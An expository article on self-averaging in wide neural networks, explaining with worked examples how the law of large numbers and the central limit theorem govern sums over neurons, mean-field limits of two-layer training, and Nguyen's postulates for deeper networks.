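# Self-averaging in wide neural networks: where the law of large numbers holds in the forward and backward pass

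## Layered networks, sums over neurons and the law of large numbers

A quantity measured on a large random system is self-averaging if its value is nearly the same for every random instance, so that one instance shows the average over all possible ones. Physicists introduced the idea for disordered solids, and machine learning theorists later applied it to neural networks, whose weights usually start as random numbers. The quantities of interest in a network are the sums that each neuron receives over a neighbouring layer of possibly thousands of neurons. When these sums self-average, equations that do not contain the number of neurons can describe the whole network. Whether they self-average differs between two-layer networks, deeper networks with averaged inputs or with independent starting weights, networks with zero-mean random weights (before and during training), networks with restricted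 connections, attention layers and very deep networks.

### A small network, forwards and backwards

An artificial neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its neurons are arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by the weight of the connection and adds up the products. This sum is the neuron's pre-activation. The neuron then applies a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$ to it and passes the result, its activation, to the next layer. A common choice of $\sigma$ is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The width of a layer is the number of neurons in it. We count layers of weights, so a network with two hidden layers of neurons between input and output is a three-layer network.

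Nguyen (2019), in *Mean Field Limit of the Learning Dynamics of Multilayer Neural Networks*, writes such a three-layer network, with hidden layers of widths $n_1$ and $n_2$ and an input $x$ of $d$ coordinates, as

$$h_{1,i} = \sum_{k=1}^{d} w_{1,ik}\,x_k, \qquad h_{2,j} = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i=1}^{n_1} w_{2,ji}\,\sigma(h_{1,i}), \qquad \hat y = \frac{1}{n_2}\sum_{j=1}^{n_2}\beta_j\,\sigma(h_{2,j}).$$

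Here $h_{1,i}$ and $h_{2,j}$ are the pre-activations in the two hidden layers, the $w$'s and $\beta$'s are weights, and $\hat y$ is the output. The forward pass evaluates these formulas from left to right. For example, suppose each hidden layer has two ReLU neurons and the input is $x=(1,2)$. First-layer weights $(1,1)$ and $(-1,1)$ give pre-activations 3 and 1, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. Second-layer weights $(1,-1)$ and $(2,0)$ then give pre-activations $\tfrac12(3-1)=1$ and $\tfrac12(6+0)=3$. With output weights $\beta=(2,1)$, the output is $\tfrac12(2\cdot 1+1\cdot 3)=2.5$.

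Training adjusts the weights so as to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the output lies from the desired one. For this a computer needs the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight, and it gets them by the chain rule, starting at the output and working back to the input. That is the backward pass. Each hidden neuron acquires a backward signal, the derivative of the output with respect to its pre-activation, which Nguyen multiplies by the layer's width to keep it of order one:

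$$b_{2,j} = \beta_j\,\sigma'(h_{2,j}), \qquad b_{1,i} = \sigma'(h_{1,i})\,\frac{1}{n_2}\sum_{j=1}^{n_2} w_{2,ji}\,b_{2,j}.$$

In the example, the backward signals are 2 and 1 in the second hidden layer, and $\tfrac12(1\cdot 2+2\cdot 1)=2$ and $\tfrac12(-1\cdot 2+0\cdot 1)=-1$ in the first. We can check the first layer's value of 2 directly. Raising the first neuron's pre-activation from 3 to 3.1 raises the output from 2.5 to 2.6, a slope of 1, and multiplying by the width of 2 gives 2.

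The weights $w_{2,ji}$ appear in both passes. The forward pass sums over $i$, the neurons of the earlier layer, and the backward pass sums over $j$, the neurons of the later layer. Nearly all the other operations are multiplications. For example, the derivative for a single weight $w_{2,ji}$ is the product of one backward signal and one activation, $b_{2,j}\,\sigma(h_{1,i})$, up to factors of width. The only other sum is over the input coordinates, whose number does not grow with the width of the network. The effect of width therefore depends on how sums over a layer behave as the layer grows.

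### Two limit theorems

Training starts from random weights, so every sum in the network is initially random. Two theorems of probability describe how sums of many random terms behave.

Let $X_1,\dots,X_n$ be independent draws from one distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $v$, and let $\bar X_n = \frac1n\sum_i X_i$ be their average. The law of large numbers is the statement that the average closes in on the mean: for every margin $\varepsilon>0$,

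$$P\big(|\bar X_n-\mu|>\varepsilon\big)\to 0 \quad\text{as } n\to\infty.$$

When the terms have finite variance $v$, the law of large numbers has a short proof. The average of $n$ terms has variance $v/n$, so by Chebyshev's inequality the probability that it differs from the mean by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $v/(n\varepsilon^2)$. For $v=1$ and $n=10{,}000$, the probability of a difference greater than 0.05 is at most 4%.

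The central limit theorem concerns the small deviation that remains. Multiply it by $\sqrt n$ and it stops shrinking; its distribution approaches a Gaussian, or bell curve, with mean zero and variance $v$:

$$\sqrt n\,(\bar X_n-\mu)\;\to\; N(0,v).$$

The shape of the original distribution drops out, provided that its variance is finite.

These theorems correspond to the two usual ways of scaling a layer. Mean-field scaling, also called $1/n$ scaling, divides a sum over $n$ neurons by $n$, as in Nguyen's network, and the result approaches a fixed number as $n$ grows. Standard scaling divides a sum of zero-mean terms by $\sqrt n$, and the result stays random, with a Gaussian distribution. The terms need zero mean in the second case because a nonzero mean $\mu$ would contribute $\sqrt n\,\mu$ to the result, which grows without bound.

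### Self-averaging in disordered materials

The term "self-averaging" comes from the physics of solids. The quantum theory of crystals relies on their atoms forming a regular, repeating lattice, which a solid with randomly scattered foreign atoms lacks. Lifshitz (1965), in *Energy Spectrum Structure and Quantum States of Disordered Condensed Systems*, asked what can still be calculated for such a solid when the number of cells $N$ goes to infinity. He concluded that any additive quantity, taken per cell, is self-averaging, meaning that in an infinite crystal it has one definite value for every random arrangement of the atoms. The density of energy levels is an example. He kept the averages over arrangements in his formulas only because they simplify the calculation. He considered a mean wave function meaningless, because wave functions describe individual quantum states and depend on where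 the foreign atoms sit.

Physicists needed the concept of self-averaging because a theory has to apply to more than one sample of a material. Castellani and Cavagna explain this in *Spin-Glass Theory for Pedestrians* using spin glasses, which are magnets whose couplings between atomic spins are random and frozen in place. If every property depended on the particular couplings, each sample would need its own theory. The free energy per spin is self-averaging because its variance across samples is of order $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of spins. A quantity that takes one value in half of the samples and a different value in the other half is not self-averaging, and its average describes no sample. A neural network fits the same picture, with the weights as the frozen disorder and the width as the size of the sample.

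The usual definition compares the variance with the mean. Write $[P]$ for the average of a quantity $P$ over random samples of size $l$, and $V_P$ for its variance. As Wiseman and Domany (1995), in *Lack of Self-Averaging in Critical Disordered Systems*, put it, $P$ is self-averaging if

$$\frac{V_P}{[P]^2}\to 0 \quad\text{as } l\to\infty.$$

Their explanation for this goes back to the physicist Robert Brout. A large sample can be divided into many blocks, each much larger than the distance over which its parts influence one another. If we neglect effects at the boundaries between blocks, the value for the whole sample is an average of independent block values, and by the central limit theorem its variance is inversely proportional to the number of blocks.

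The argument fails when no such blocks exist. At a critical point, the temperature at which a material changes phase, correlations span the whole sample, whatever its size. Wiseman and Domany simulated a square lattice of spins, with each bond randomly assigned one of two coupling strengths with equal probability. Far from the critical temperature, the variance of every quantity they examined fell as $1/l^2$, as Brout's argument predicts in two dimensions. At the critical temperature, the relative variance of the magnetization and of the susceptibility (the response to a magnetic field) did not go to zero, and the variance of the energy fell more slowly than $1/l^2$. Larger samples at the critical point have no more independent regions than smaller ones, so simulating larger samples cannot make up for simulating only a few.

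Self-averaging depends on additivity as much as on independence. Castellani and Cavagna point out that the free energy of a spin glass self-averages, but the partition function, whose logarithm gives the free energy, in general does not, because it grows exponentially with $N$. For example, suppose $N$ independent factors are each 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. Their product has a mean of exactly 1 for every $N$, but at $N=100$ a typical product is near $6\times10^{-7}$, and a few enormous products keep the mean at 1. The logarithm of the product does self-average, because it is a sum of $N$ independent terms.

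*Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) uses a looser definition, which requires only that the quantity lie within $\epsilon(N)$ of its average with probability $1-\epsilon(N)$, for some $\epsilon(N)$ that goes to zero. The two definitions differ when the mean is zero. An average of $n$ independent zero-mean terms converges to 0, so it satisfies the looser definition, but its relative variance is infinite at every $n$. This difference matters for a neuron because an input that shrinks to zero is predictable but carries almost no signal to the next layer.

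### When a sum over a layer averages

Neurons in a network are rarely independent, so the $v/n$ of the textbook case needs a correction. Suppose that $n$ terms each have variance $v$ and that the covariance between two different terms, averaged over all pairs, is $c$. The variance of their sum contains $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances. Dividing by $n^2$ gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar X_n)=\frac{v}{n}+\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)c.$$

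Adding neurons shrinks only the first part. With $v=1$ and $c=0.01$, a correlation too weak to see in a scatter plot, the standard deviation of the average is 0.141 at 100 neurons and 0.1005 at 10,000, and it never drops below 0.1. With independent terms, it would be 0.01 at 10,000 neurons. At a correlation of 0.01, the average over an infinitely wide layer therefore fluctuates about as much as an average over 100 independent neurons.

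Deeper networks have such correlations built in. As Nguyen notes, the neurons of a two-layer network share no weights, whereas all neurons in a layer of a multilayer network receive signals from the same neurons in the adjacent layer. Fluctuations in those shared signals therefore affect the whole layer. The average over neurons still converges if their mean covariance $c$ goes to zero as the width $n$ grows. If $c$ falls like $1/n$, the variance of the average also falls like $1/n$, with a larger constant. If $c$ falls only like $1/\sqrt n$, the standard deviation of the average shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$, so reducing it tenfold takes ten thousand times as many neurons.

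Self-averaging also requires that no single term dominate. If one connection carries half of the total weight in an average and the others share the rest equally, the variance of the average stays above $v/4$ however many other terms there are, even when the terms are independent and each has variance $v$. The standard deviation therefore stays above half that of a single term.

The terms should also play similar roles. Nguyen postulates, as a heuristic, that one can replace a sum of sufficiently many terms, one per neuron and symmetric in their roles, with an integral over a probability distribution of neurons. Symmetric terms need not be identical. In *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks*, Lesser and Chowdhury (2026) randomly assign each neuron one of two nonlinear functions, the first with probability $p$, and keep the assignment fixed.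 As the width grows, the layer's mean squared activation still converges to $p$ times the value for the first function plus $1-p$ times the value for the second. Independent terms with systematically different roles can also average out if their variances stay bounded, but the resulting value depends on each neuron's own distribution, so writing it down requires listing the neurons.

### One layer under both scalings

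A single layer of ReLU neurons shows how much the choice of scaling matters. If a fixed input has length 1 and the first-layer weights are independent standard normal variables, then the $n$ pre-activations $z_i$ are also independent standard normal variables. The activations $a_i=\max(z_i,0)$ have mean $1/\sqrt{2\pi}\approx0.399$ and mean square $\tfrac12$. A neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum of these activations, with weights $w_i$ that are independent of them.

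With 1/n scaling and weights of mean 1 and variance 1, the input to the next neuron is $\frac1n\sum_i w_i a_i$. Each term $w_i a_i$ has mean 0.399. Its mean square is $2\times\tfrac12=1$, because $w_i^2$ has mean 2 and $a_i^2$ has mean $\tfrac12$, so its variance is $1-0.159=0.841$ and its standard deviation is 0.917. The neuron's input therefore has mean 0.399 and standard deviation $0.917/\sqrt n$.

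If the weights instead have mean 0 and variance 1 and the sum is divided by $\sqrt n$, the input $\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_i w_i a_i$ has mean 0 and variance $1\times\tfrac12$, so its standard deviation is 0.707 at every width. Widening the layer brings the distribution closer to a Gaussian but does not narrow it.

The mean squared activation of the layer in that second network, $q=\frac1n\sum_i a_i^2$, does settle as $n$ grows, though. It is an average of independent terms with mean 0.5. The mean of $a_i^4$ is $\tfrac32$, so each term has variance $\tfrac32-\tfrac14=1.25$, and $q$ has standard deviation $1.118/\sqrt n$.

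| Width $n$ | Input, 1/n scaling (mean 0.399): standard deviation | Input, 1/√n scaling (mean 0): standard deviation | Mean squared activation (mean 0.5): standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.092 | 0.707 | 0.112 |
| 10,000 | 0.0092 | 0.707 | 0.0112 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0009 | 0.707 | 0.0011 |

The last two columns are related. If the activations are held fixed and only the weights $w_i$ are redrawn from a Gaussian, the neuron's input is exactly Gaussian with variance $q$. The law of large numbers makes $q$ nearly deterministic in a wide layer, but the input remains a random draw from that Gaussian. Lesser and Chowdhury describe networks with standard scaling in the same way: the central limit theorem makes the pre-activations Gaussian, and the layer variance fluctuates by order $1/\sqrt n$. They ran their simulations at width 500 with several random seeds to check that the fluctuations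 were small. In the ReLU example, the formula gives a fluctuation of 0.05 at that width, a tenth of the mean, which is small but easy to see in a single run.

With 1/n scaling, both the input to each neuron and the layer's statistics are therefore deterministic, whereas with 1/√n scaling only the statistics are. For example, two copies of a network with width 10,000 might start from different random seeds. With 1/n scaling, their inputs to any given neuron of the next layer would typically differ by about 0.013. With 1/√n scaling, these inputs would differ by about 1, but the mean squared activations would agree to within about 0.016.

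## Two-layer networks: a single average, at the output

A two-layer network contains only one sum over neurons, the one that produces its output:

$$\hat y_n(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma(x;\theta_i).$$

From here on, $\sigma(x;\theta_i)$ is neuron $i$'s full contribution to the output. Usually this is $\beta_i\,\varphi(\langle w_i,x\rangle+b_i)$, where $\varphi$ is the nonlinear function and $\theta_i=(\beta_i,w_i,b_i)$ contains the neuron's $D$ weights. The pre-activation $\langle w_i,x\rangle+b_i$ sums over the $d$ input coordinates, not over neurons.

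The backward pass contains no sum over neurons at all. For a loss $\mathcal L(y,\hat y)$ with derivative $\mathcal L'$ in its second argument, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_{\theta_i}\mathcal L=\mathcal L'\big(y,\hat y_n(x)\big)\cdot\frac1n\,\nabla_\theta\sigma(x;\theta_i).$$

The first factor is the same for all neurons, and the last depends only on the neuron's own weights. The other $n-1$ neurons therefore influence neuron $i$ only through the output $\hat y_n(x)$. (In deeper networks, hidden neurons receive sums over neurons as well.)

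The factor $1/n$ in this derivative would slow training down as the network widens. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes one training example at a time and moves every weight a small step against its derivative. With learning rate $\alpha$, each neuron would move by about $\alpha/n$ per step, and so would the output, which is an average of the neurons' contributions. Multiplying the learning rate by $n$ cancels the factor. This is the version that Nguyen uses:

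$$\theta_i^{k+1}=\theta_i^k-\alpha\,\mathcal L'\big(y^k,\hat y_n(x^k)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\sigma(x^k;\theta_i^k).$$

Neurons now move at a speed that does not depend on $n$, so feature learning survives in the limit of infinite width.

### From neurons to a distribution of neurons

Swapping two neurons leaves the output unchanged. The output depends only on which weights occur in the layer and how often, that is, on the distribution $\rho$ of the neurons' weights. We can therefore write it as an integral:

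$$\hat y(x;\rho)=\int\sigma(x;\theta)\,\rho(d\theta).$$

The integral exactly equals the output of a network with $n$ neurons if $\rho$ places a mass of $1/n$ on each neuron's weights. If we instead choose a smooth $\rho$ and draw $n$ neurons from it independently, the network's output differs from the integral by about $1/\sqrt n$.

For the squared loss $(y-\hat y)^2$, three heuristic steps give the equation for how $\rho$ changes during training. A proof comes later.

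1. Let the learning rate go to zero and measure training time as $t=k\alpha$. In any short stretch of time the network then takes very many tiny steps, and the randomness of the training examples averages out. This is the law of large numbers again, applied to examples instead of neurons. With $\mathbb E$ denoting the average over the data,
$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt}=-2\,\mathbb E\big[(\hat y_n(x)-y)\,\nabla_\theta\sigma(x;\theta_i)\big].$$
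2. Replace the finite network's output $\hat y_n(x)$ with the integral $\hat y(x;\rho_t)$, where $\rho_t$ is the distribution of neurons at time $t$.
3. All neurons start as draws from the same distribution $\rho_0$ and follow the same rule, so they share a distribution at every later time. That distribution must be $\rho_t$ itself, and the index $i$ drops out:
$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-2\,\mathbb E\big[(\hat y(x;\rho_t)-y)\,\nabla_\theta\sigma(x;\theta)\big],\qquad \theta\sim\rho_t.$$

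The distribution determines the velocity of each neuron, and the velocities determine how the distribution changes. The width $n$ no longer appears.

Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, write this as an equation for $\rho_t$ alone. They define

$$V(\theta)=-\mathbb E[y\,\sigma(x;\theta)],\qquad U(\theta,\theta')=\mathbb E[\sigma(x;\theta)\,\sigma(x;\theta')],\qquad \Psi(\theta;\rho)=V(\theta)+\int U(\theta,\theta')\,\rho(d\theta').$$

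$V$ is low for a neuron whose contribution correlates with the desired output, and $U$ is high for two neurons that contribute the same thing. A neuron's velocity is $-2\nabla\Psi$. For any smooth function $g$, the average of $g$ over the neurons therefore changes at the rate $-2\int\nabla g\cdot\nabla\Psi\,\rho_t$, and integration by parts gives

$$\partial_t\rho_t=2\,\nabla\cdot\big(\rho_t\,\nabla\Psi(\theta;\rho_t)\big).$$

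The same equation describes a gas of particles that slide downhill on a landscape $\Psi$, where the landscape itself changes as the gas moves.

The average loss over the data, called the risk, is a convex function of $\rho$, so it has no bad local minima in the space of distributions. Training can still get stuck, because the neurons' weights change continuously and cannot jump to distant values that would lower the risk. Mei and colleagues demonstrated this with a network of 800 neurons, 320 inputs and a non-monotone activation function, trained to tell apart two Gaussian clouds with the same centre but different spreads. The risk became small from one scale of starting weights but stayed high from another. The limiting equation predicted both outcomes.

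### How good the best finite network is

With the best possible weights, a wide finite network does almost as well as an infinite one. Let $\rho_*$ be the distribution with the lowest risk $R(\rho_*)$, and let $K$ be a bound on the mean squared contribution of its neurons, $\int U(\theta,\theta)\,\rho_*(d\theta)$. Mei and colleagues prove that the lowest risk of a network with $n$ neurons exceeds $R(\rho_*)$ by at most $K/n$.

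The proof is short. A finite network is itself a distribution with mass $1/n$ on each neuron, so it cannot do better than $\rho_*$. In the other direction, draw $n$ neurons independently from $\rho_*$. The average risk of such a network exceeds $R(\rho_*)$ by exactly

$$\frac1n\left(\int U(\theta,\theta)\,\rho_*(d\theta)-\iint U(\theta,\theta')\,\rho_*(d\theta)\,\rho_*(d\theta')\right)\le\frac Kn.$$

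The expression in brackets is the variance of one neuron's contribution, averaged over inputs, so this is the usual $v/n$ variance of an average of $n$ independent terms. At least one draw does no worse than the average draw, so a finite network this good exists. For $K=1$, some network of a thousand neurons comes within 0.001 of the best infinite network. Training may not find such weights.

### Why the neurons stay nearly independent

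Step 2 of the derivation relied on the law of large numbers, but the neurons are independent only at the start. After the first update, each neuron's weights depend on those of all the others. Averaging still works because neuron $j$ affects neuron $i$ only through the output, where its share is $1/n$. Probability theorists call this propagation of chaos, where "chaos" means the independence of particles (here, neurons), which approximately persists as they interact.

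A toy case that we can solve by hand shows how weak the dependence is. Let each neuron's contribution be a single number $\theta_i$, and let the desired output be 1. With squared loss, every neuron obeys $d\theta_i/dt=2(1-\bar\theta)$, where $\bar\theta$ is the average over neurons. If the starting values are independent with variance $v$, the covariance between any two neurons at time $t$ is

$$-\frac vn\big(1-e^{-4t}\big).$$

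The interaction creates a correlation, but only of order $1/n$. At a width of 10,000, the correlation ends at $-0.0001$. The variance of the output is $\frac vn e^{-4t}$, so in this example training removes the randomness that the starting values put into the output.

For the general case, Mei and colleagues pair each neuron with an imaginary twin. The twin starts with the same weights, but its velocity comes from the limiting distribution $\rho_t$ and not from the actual other neurons. Twins never interact, so they stay exactly independent, and the law of large numbers applies to them at all times. What remains is to bound the largest distance $\Delta(t)$ between a neuron and its twin. Their velocities differ for several reasons:

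- The neuron and its twin sit at slightly different places, which adds at most a constant times $\Delta$.
- The other neurons have moved away from their own twins, which adds at most another constant times $\Delta$.
- The $n$ twins only approximate $\rho_t$, with an error of order $\sqrt{D/n}$.
- The steps have finite size and use random examples, which adds an error of order $\sqrt{\alpha D}$.

Together these give $\Delta(t)\le K\int_0^t\Delta(s)\,ds+\text{error}$, with a new constant $K$. A standard result called Grönwall's inequality turns this into $\Delta(t)\le e^{Kt}\cdot\text{error}$.

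The resulting theorem covers all training steps up to a time $T$. With probability at least $1-e^{-z^2}$, the risk of the finite network differs from that of the limit by at most

$$C\,e^{CT}\sqrt{\max(1/n,\alpha)}\,\Big(\sqrt{D+\log(n/\alpha)}+z\Big).$$

For a fixed $T$, the limit is therefore accurate once $n$ is much larger than $D$ and $\alpha$ is much smaller than $1/D$. In an ordinary network $D=d+2$, so this requires a width well above the input dimension. The number of training examples, $T/\alpha$, is then of order $D$ and does not grow with the width. The theorem assumes that $\sigma$ and the labels are bounded, that the gradients are well behaved and that training uses each example once. ReLU is unbounded, but the limiting equation still tracked the risk closely in the paper's simulation with 800 ReLU neurons and 320 inputs, where the width was only two and a half times the input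 dimension.

Three other groups published closely related limits in 2018. Lénaïc Chizat and Francis Bach used the convexity in $\rho$ to prove that, under suitable conditions, training in the infinite-width limit converges to a global minimum. Grant Rotskoff and Eric Vanden-Eijnden treated the weights as interacting particles and also studied the fluctuations around the limit. Justin Sirignano and Konstantinos Spiliopoulos proved a law of large numbers for the SGD dynamics and then a central limit theorem.

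### How long the approximation lasts

The factor $e^{CT}$ is a serious weakness of the bound. It comes from assuming that the distance between a neuron and its twin always grows at the fastest rate possible anywhere. If that rate is 1 and the initial error is $1/\sqrt n$, the bound becomes useless at $t=\tfrac12\ln n$, which is 4.6 for 10,000 neurons. Doubling that time takes 100 million neurons. Mei and colleagues do not expect a better bound in general, because their conditions allow unstable dynamics. For example, a neuron balanced on a ridge of $\Psi$ can fall to either side depending on a tiny error.

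But many learning problems take a long time and are not that unstable. *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time* (Glasgow, Wu and Bruna, 2025) studies targets that depend on a single direction of a $d$-dimensional Gaussian input. The neurons have weight vectors of length 1, and a random one starts with an overlap $u$ of about $1/\sqrt d$ with the target direction. How long it takes to escape this small overlap depends on the target's information exponent, the degree of the lowest term in its expansion in Hermite polynomials (the natural polynomials for Gaussian inputs). For an exponent of 4, the overlap at first grows roughly as $du/dt=u^3$, up to constants, and escape takes a time of about $d/2$. A factor of $e^{CT}$ would then require a width exponential in $d$. Earlier bounds for finite widths mostly covered times up to order $\log d$. Bounds that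 hold for all time existed for training with added noise, but there the training time tends to be exponential instead.

The same simplified equation shows that the worst case is too pessimistic, because errors grow slowly while the neuron moves slowly on the plateau. A small error $\delta$ in the overlap grows as $d\delta/dt=3u^2\delta$. Dividing by $du/dt=u^3$ gives $d\ln\delta=3\,d\ln u$, so $\delta$ grows in proportion to $u^3$. For $d=100$ the overlap rises from 0.1 to 1, so the error grows by a factor of 1,000. Applying the maximum growth rate of 3 for the entire time of 50 would instead give a factor of $e^{150}$, or about $10^{65}$.

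Glasgow and colleagues make this rigorous by proving that the distance between the finite network and its limit is at most a polynomial in $d$ and $T$, divided by the square root of the width or of the number of training examples, whichever is smaller. The theorem requires the target to be a network with a few "teacher" neurons that play symmetric roles. The landscape near each teacher neuron must be strongly convex, so that it pulls nearby neurons in and damps their errors. A shift in one neuron must also affect the others by at most order $1/T$ on average. This last condition guards against errors that compound because neurons leave the plateau at different times. One neuron could amplify an error and pass it to a neuron that has yet to leave, which would amplify it again, and a chain of these polynomial factors could multiply into an exponential one.

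For single-direction targets with information exponent $k\ge4$, the paper verifies the conditions and proves that $d^{13k}$ neurons and $d^{11k}$ examples suffice. At $d=10$ and $k=4$ that is $10^{52}$ neurons, so the result is useful for the form of the dependence on $d$ and $k$, not as practical advice. According to the paper, some of the conditions are probably unnecessary.

A long plateau at the start is only one way for training to take long. The loss can also fall quickly at first and then creep towards zero. Glasgow and Bruna (2026), in *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks*, handle this second case with a bound that holds for all time. Let $\mathcal L_t$ be the loss of the infinite network at time $t$, above the lowest achievable value. The force on every neuron is proportional to the remaining error of the network, so the rate at which deviations grow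 is at most $C\sqrt{\mathcal L_t}$. The total amplification is then at most

$$\exp\Big(C\int_0^\infty\sqrt{\mathcal L_t}\,dt\Big),$$

which is finite if the loss falls faster than $t^{-2}$. For example, with $\mathcal L_t=(1+t)^{-4}$ the integral is 1, and errors never grow by more than a factor of $e^C$.

That is not quite enough, because new errors keep entering throughout training. Individual neurons may drift ever further from their twins. Glasgow and Bruna give a simple linear system in which this happens, in directions that barely change the output. They therefore bound only the difference between the two networks' outputs, which is what "weak" means in their title. They follow that difference up to a time of about $n^{1/6}$. By then both networks have small loss, and since gradient descent with small steps does not raise the loss, both outputs stay near the target and hence near each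 other.

If $\mathcal L_t$ falls as $t^{-p}$ with $p>2$, the mean squared difference between the outputs is at most of order $n^{-\min(1,\,p/6)}$ at all times, up to logarithms and a polynomial in $d$. This gives $n^{-1/2}$ for $p=3$ and $1/n$ for $p>6$. The proof assumes a smooth nonlinear function and training of the first layer only, but nothing about the landscape near the optimum. The constants grow exponentially with the length of any initial plateau, so the result covers plateaus of order $\log d$ but not the slow escapes of the 2025 theorem.

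Whether losses fall fast enough depends on the task. In simulations with 32,768 ReLU neurons and 128 inputs, the integral of $\sqrt{\mathcal L_t}$ levelled off for all four target functions, but with two inputs it kept growing for the least smooth one. The paper reporting these simulations notes that the loss on many real tasks falls more slowly than $t^{-2}$. For those tasks, nobody has yet found a proof or a counterexample.

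### The fluctuations that remain

At any fixed training time, the output of a wide network still deviates from its limit by about $1/\sqrt n$. Descours, Guillin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Wide Two-Layer Neural Networks*, describe these deviations completely. They leave the learning rate unmultiplied, so each neuron moves by about $\alpha/n$ per step, and train for $nt$ steps. The output is then approximately

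$$\hat y_n(x)\approx\hat y(x;\rho_t)+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\,G_t(x),$$

where $G_t(x)$ is Gaussian with mean zero. The variance of the output is of order $1/n$, so the output is self-averaging wherever the limit $\hat y(x;\rho_t)$ is not zero.

The randomness in $G_t$ comes from the starting weights and the choice of training examples. At this learning rate, each of the $nt$ examples shifts the output by a random amount of order $\alpha/n$. The variances of these shifts add up to about $nt\cdot(\alpha/n)^2=\alpha^2t/n$, which is the same order in $n$ as the variance from the starting weights.

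Earlier central limit theorems, by Sirignano and Spiliopoulos and then by Descours and co-workers, described the limiting fluctuations as the solution of a random evolution equation, which left their variance implicit. The 2026 paper derives the variance explicitly by working backwards through training. To find the variance of the output at input $x$ and time $t$, it computes a function $f_r(\theta)$ that measures how much a neuron with weights $\theta$ at an earlier time $r$ contributes to that output, both directly and through its effect on all the other neurons. The variance of $f_0$ over the random starting weights gives the first part of the output variance, and the effect of each training example on the average of $f_r$ gives the second.

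Practitioners often train several networks from different random starts to measure how much a prediction depends on chance. The formula could replace this compute-heavy procedure, since it needs only the limiting trajectory and one backward equation. The paper tests the formula on a one-dimensional regression problem, using a single very wide network to approximate the exact limit, which reintroduces some randomness.

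Practical training computes each step from a small random batch of examples. Descours and Lacour (2026), in *Fluctuations of Nonlinear Observables in Mean Field Neural Network Training*, give the variance for batches of random size $B$:

$$\operatorname{Var}[G_t(x)]=\operatorname{Var}\big[f_0(\theta_0)\big]+\alpha^2\,\mathbb E\Big[\frac1B\Big]\int_0^t\operatorname{Var}\big[q_r\big]\,dr.$$

Here $\theta_0$ is a random starting weight vector, and $q_r$ is the push that one random training example gives to the final output at time $r$. Larger batches reduce only the second term, which depends on batch size through the average of $1/B$. Batches of 10 or 40, chosen with equal probability, are therefore as noisy as constant batches of 16, although their average size is 25.

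The same paper extends the theorem from the output to quantities that depend nonlinearly on the neurons' distribution, such as the loss. It uses the delta method from statistics, which approximates a smooth function by its slope near the limit. If the quantity is differentiable in a suitable sense, its fluctuations are again Gaussian and of order $1/\sqrt n$, and their size is the slope times the fluctuation of the distribution. For example, if the limiting error at a single input is 0.5, $G_t(x)$ has a standard deviation of 2 and the width is 10,000, then the output fluctuates by 0.02 and the squared error by $2\times0.5\times0.02=0.02$. If the limiting error is zero, the slope is zero and the squared error fluctuates only at order $1/n$, here about 0.0004.

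Descours and Lacour also consider a physical example in which a network fits temperature measurements from different places and times. They estimate the material's thermal diffusivity, which measures how fast heat spreads through it, as a ratio of two integrals involving the network's derivatives. Their theorem gives a Gaussian error bar for the effect of finite width on this estimate.

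## Deeper networks with averaged inputs: the forward and backward pass at hidden neurons

In a two-layer network, the output is the only average over neurons. With a second hidden layer, hidden neurons receive such averages too. We call the neurons of the two hidden layers first-layer and second-layer neurons. A second-layer neuron sums over the first-layer neurons in the forward pass, and a first-layer neuron sums over the second-layer neurons in the backward pass. In 2019, Nguyen derived how these sums behave in a three-layer network with hidden widths $n_1$ and $n_2$ under $1/n$ scaling. Both sums self-average, and equations that do not contain $n_1$ or $n_2$ describe how the whole network trains.

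The two-layer argument does not carry over directly, for two reasons. All second-layer neurons take input from the same first-layer neurons, so their errors are correlated. A second-layer neuron also has $n_1$ incoming weights, so the number of parameters that describe it grows as the network widens. In the two-layer case, each neuron was a point in a space of fixed dimension $D$, and the limit was a distribution over that space. For second-layer neurons, we first have to find such a space.

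### Two postulates

Nguyen starts from the symmetry among the neurons of a layer and postulates two properties.

Marginal uniformity is the principle that a law governing one neuron governs every neuron in its layer, provided the law depends on the other neurons in the layer only through statistics of the whole layer. The two-layer derivation already used this principle when the index $i$ dropped out.

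Self-averaging: for a sufficiently wide layer,

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n g(u_i,A_i)\approx\int g(u,a)\,\mu(da)\,\rho(du,d\mu).$$

Here $u_i$ is the known properties of neuron $i$, and $A_i$ is a random quantity that neuron $i$ draws independently from its own distribution $\mu_i$. The distribution $\rho$ describes how the pairs $(u,\mu)$ are spread over the layer. The right-hand side averages over each neuron's randomness and over the neurons. For example, suppose half of the neurons have $u=1$ and draw $A$ as 0 or 2 with equal probability, while the other half have $u=3$ and always $A=1$. With $g=uA$, the integral is $\tfrac12\cdot1+\tfrac12\cdot3=2$. In a layer of 10,000 neurons, the sum on the left has a standard deviation of 0.007 around that value.

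Symmetry alone does not guarantee self-averaging, which also requires the neurons to be nearly independent. If every neuron in a layer were a copy of one random neuron, the neurons would be interchangeable, but their average would be as random as a single neuron. Nguyen assumes near-independence partway through training without proving it.

### A neuron as a random rule

A first-layer neuron is easy to describe because its weight vector $w_{1,i}$ has $d$ entries, one per input coordinate, and $d$ does not grow with the width.

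For a second-layer neuron $j$, Nguyen replaces the list of incoming weights with a random rule $\nu_j$ that generates them. The rule takes the weight vector $w$ of a first-layer neuron and returns a probability distribution $\nu_j(\cdot\,|\,w)$ for the weight connecting the two neurons. The actual weight $w_{2,ji}$ is one draw from $\nu_j(\cdot\,|\,w_{1,i})$. Such a rule is called a stochastic kernel, and is unrelated to the kernels that average products of activations. For example, a rule could set the weight to 2 whenever the first entry of $w$ is positive, and otherwise to 0 or 1 with equal probability.

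A wider first layer only means applying the same rule more times, so the description no longer depends on $n_1$. It still covers every network, because suitable rules can generate any weight matrix.

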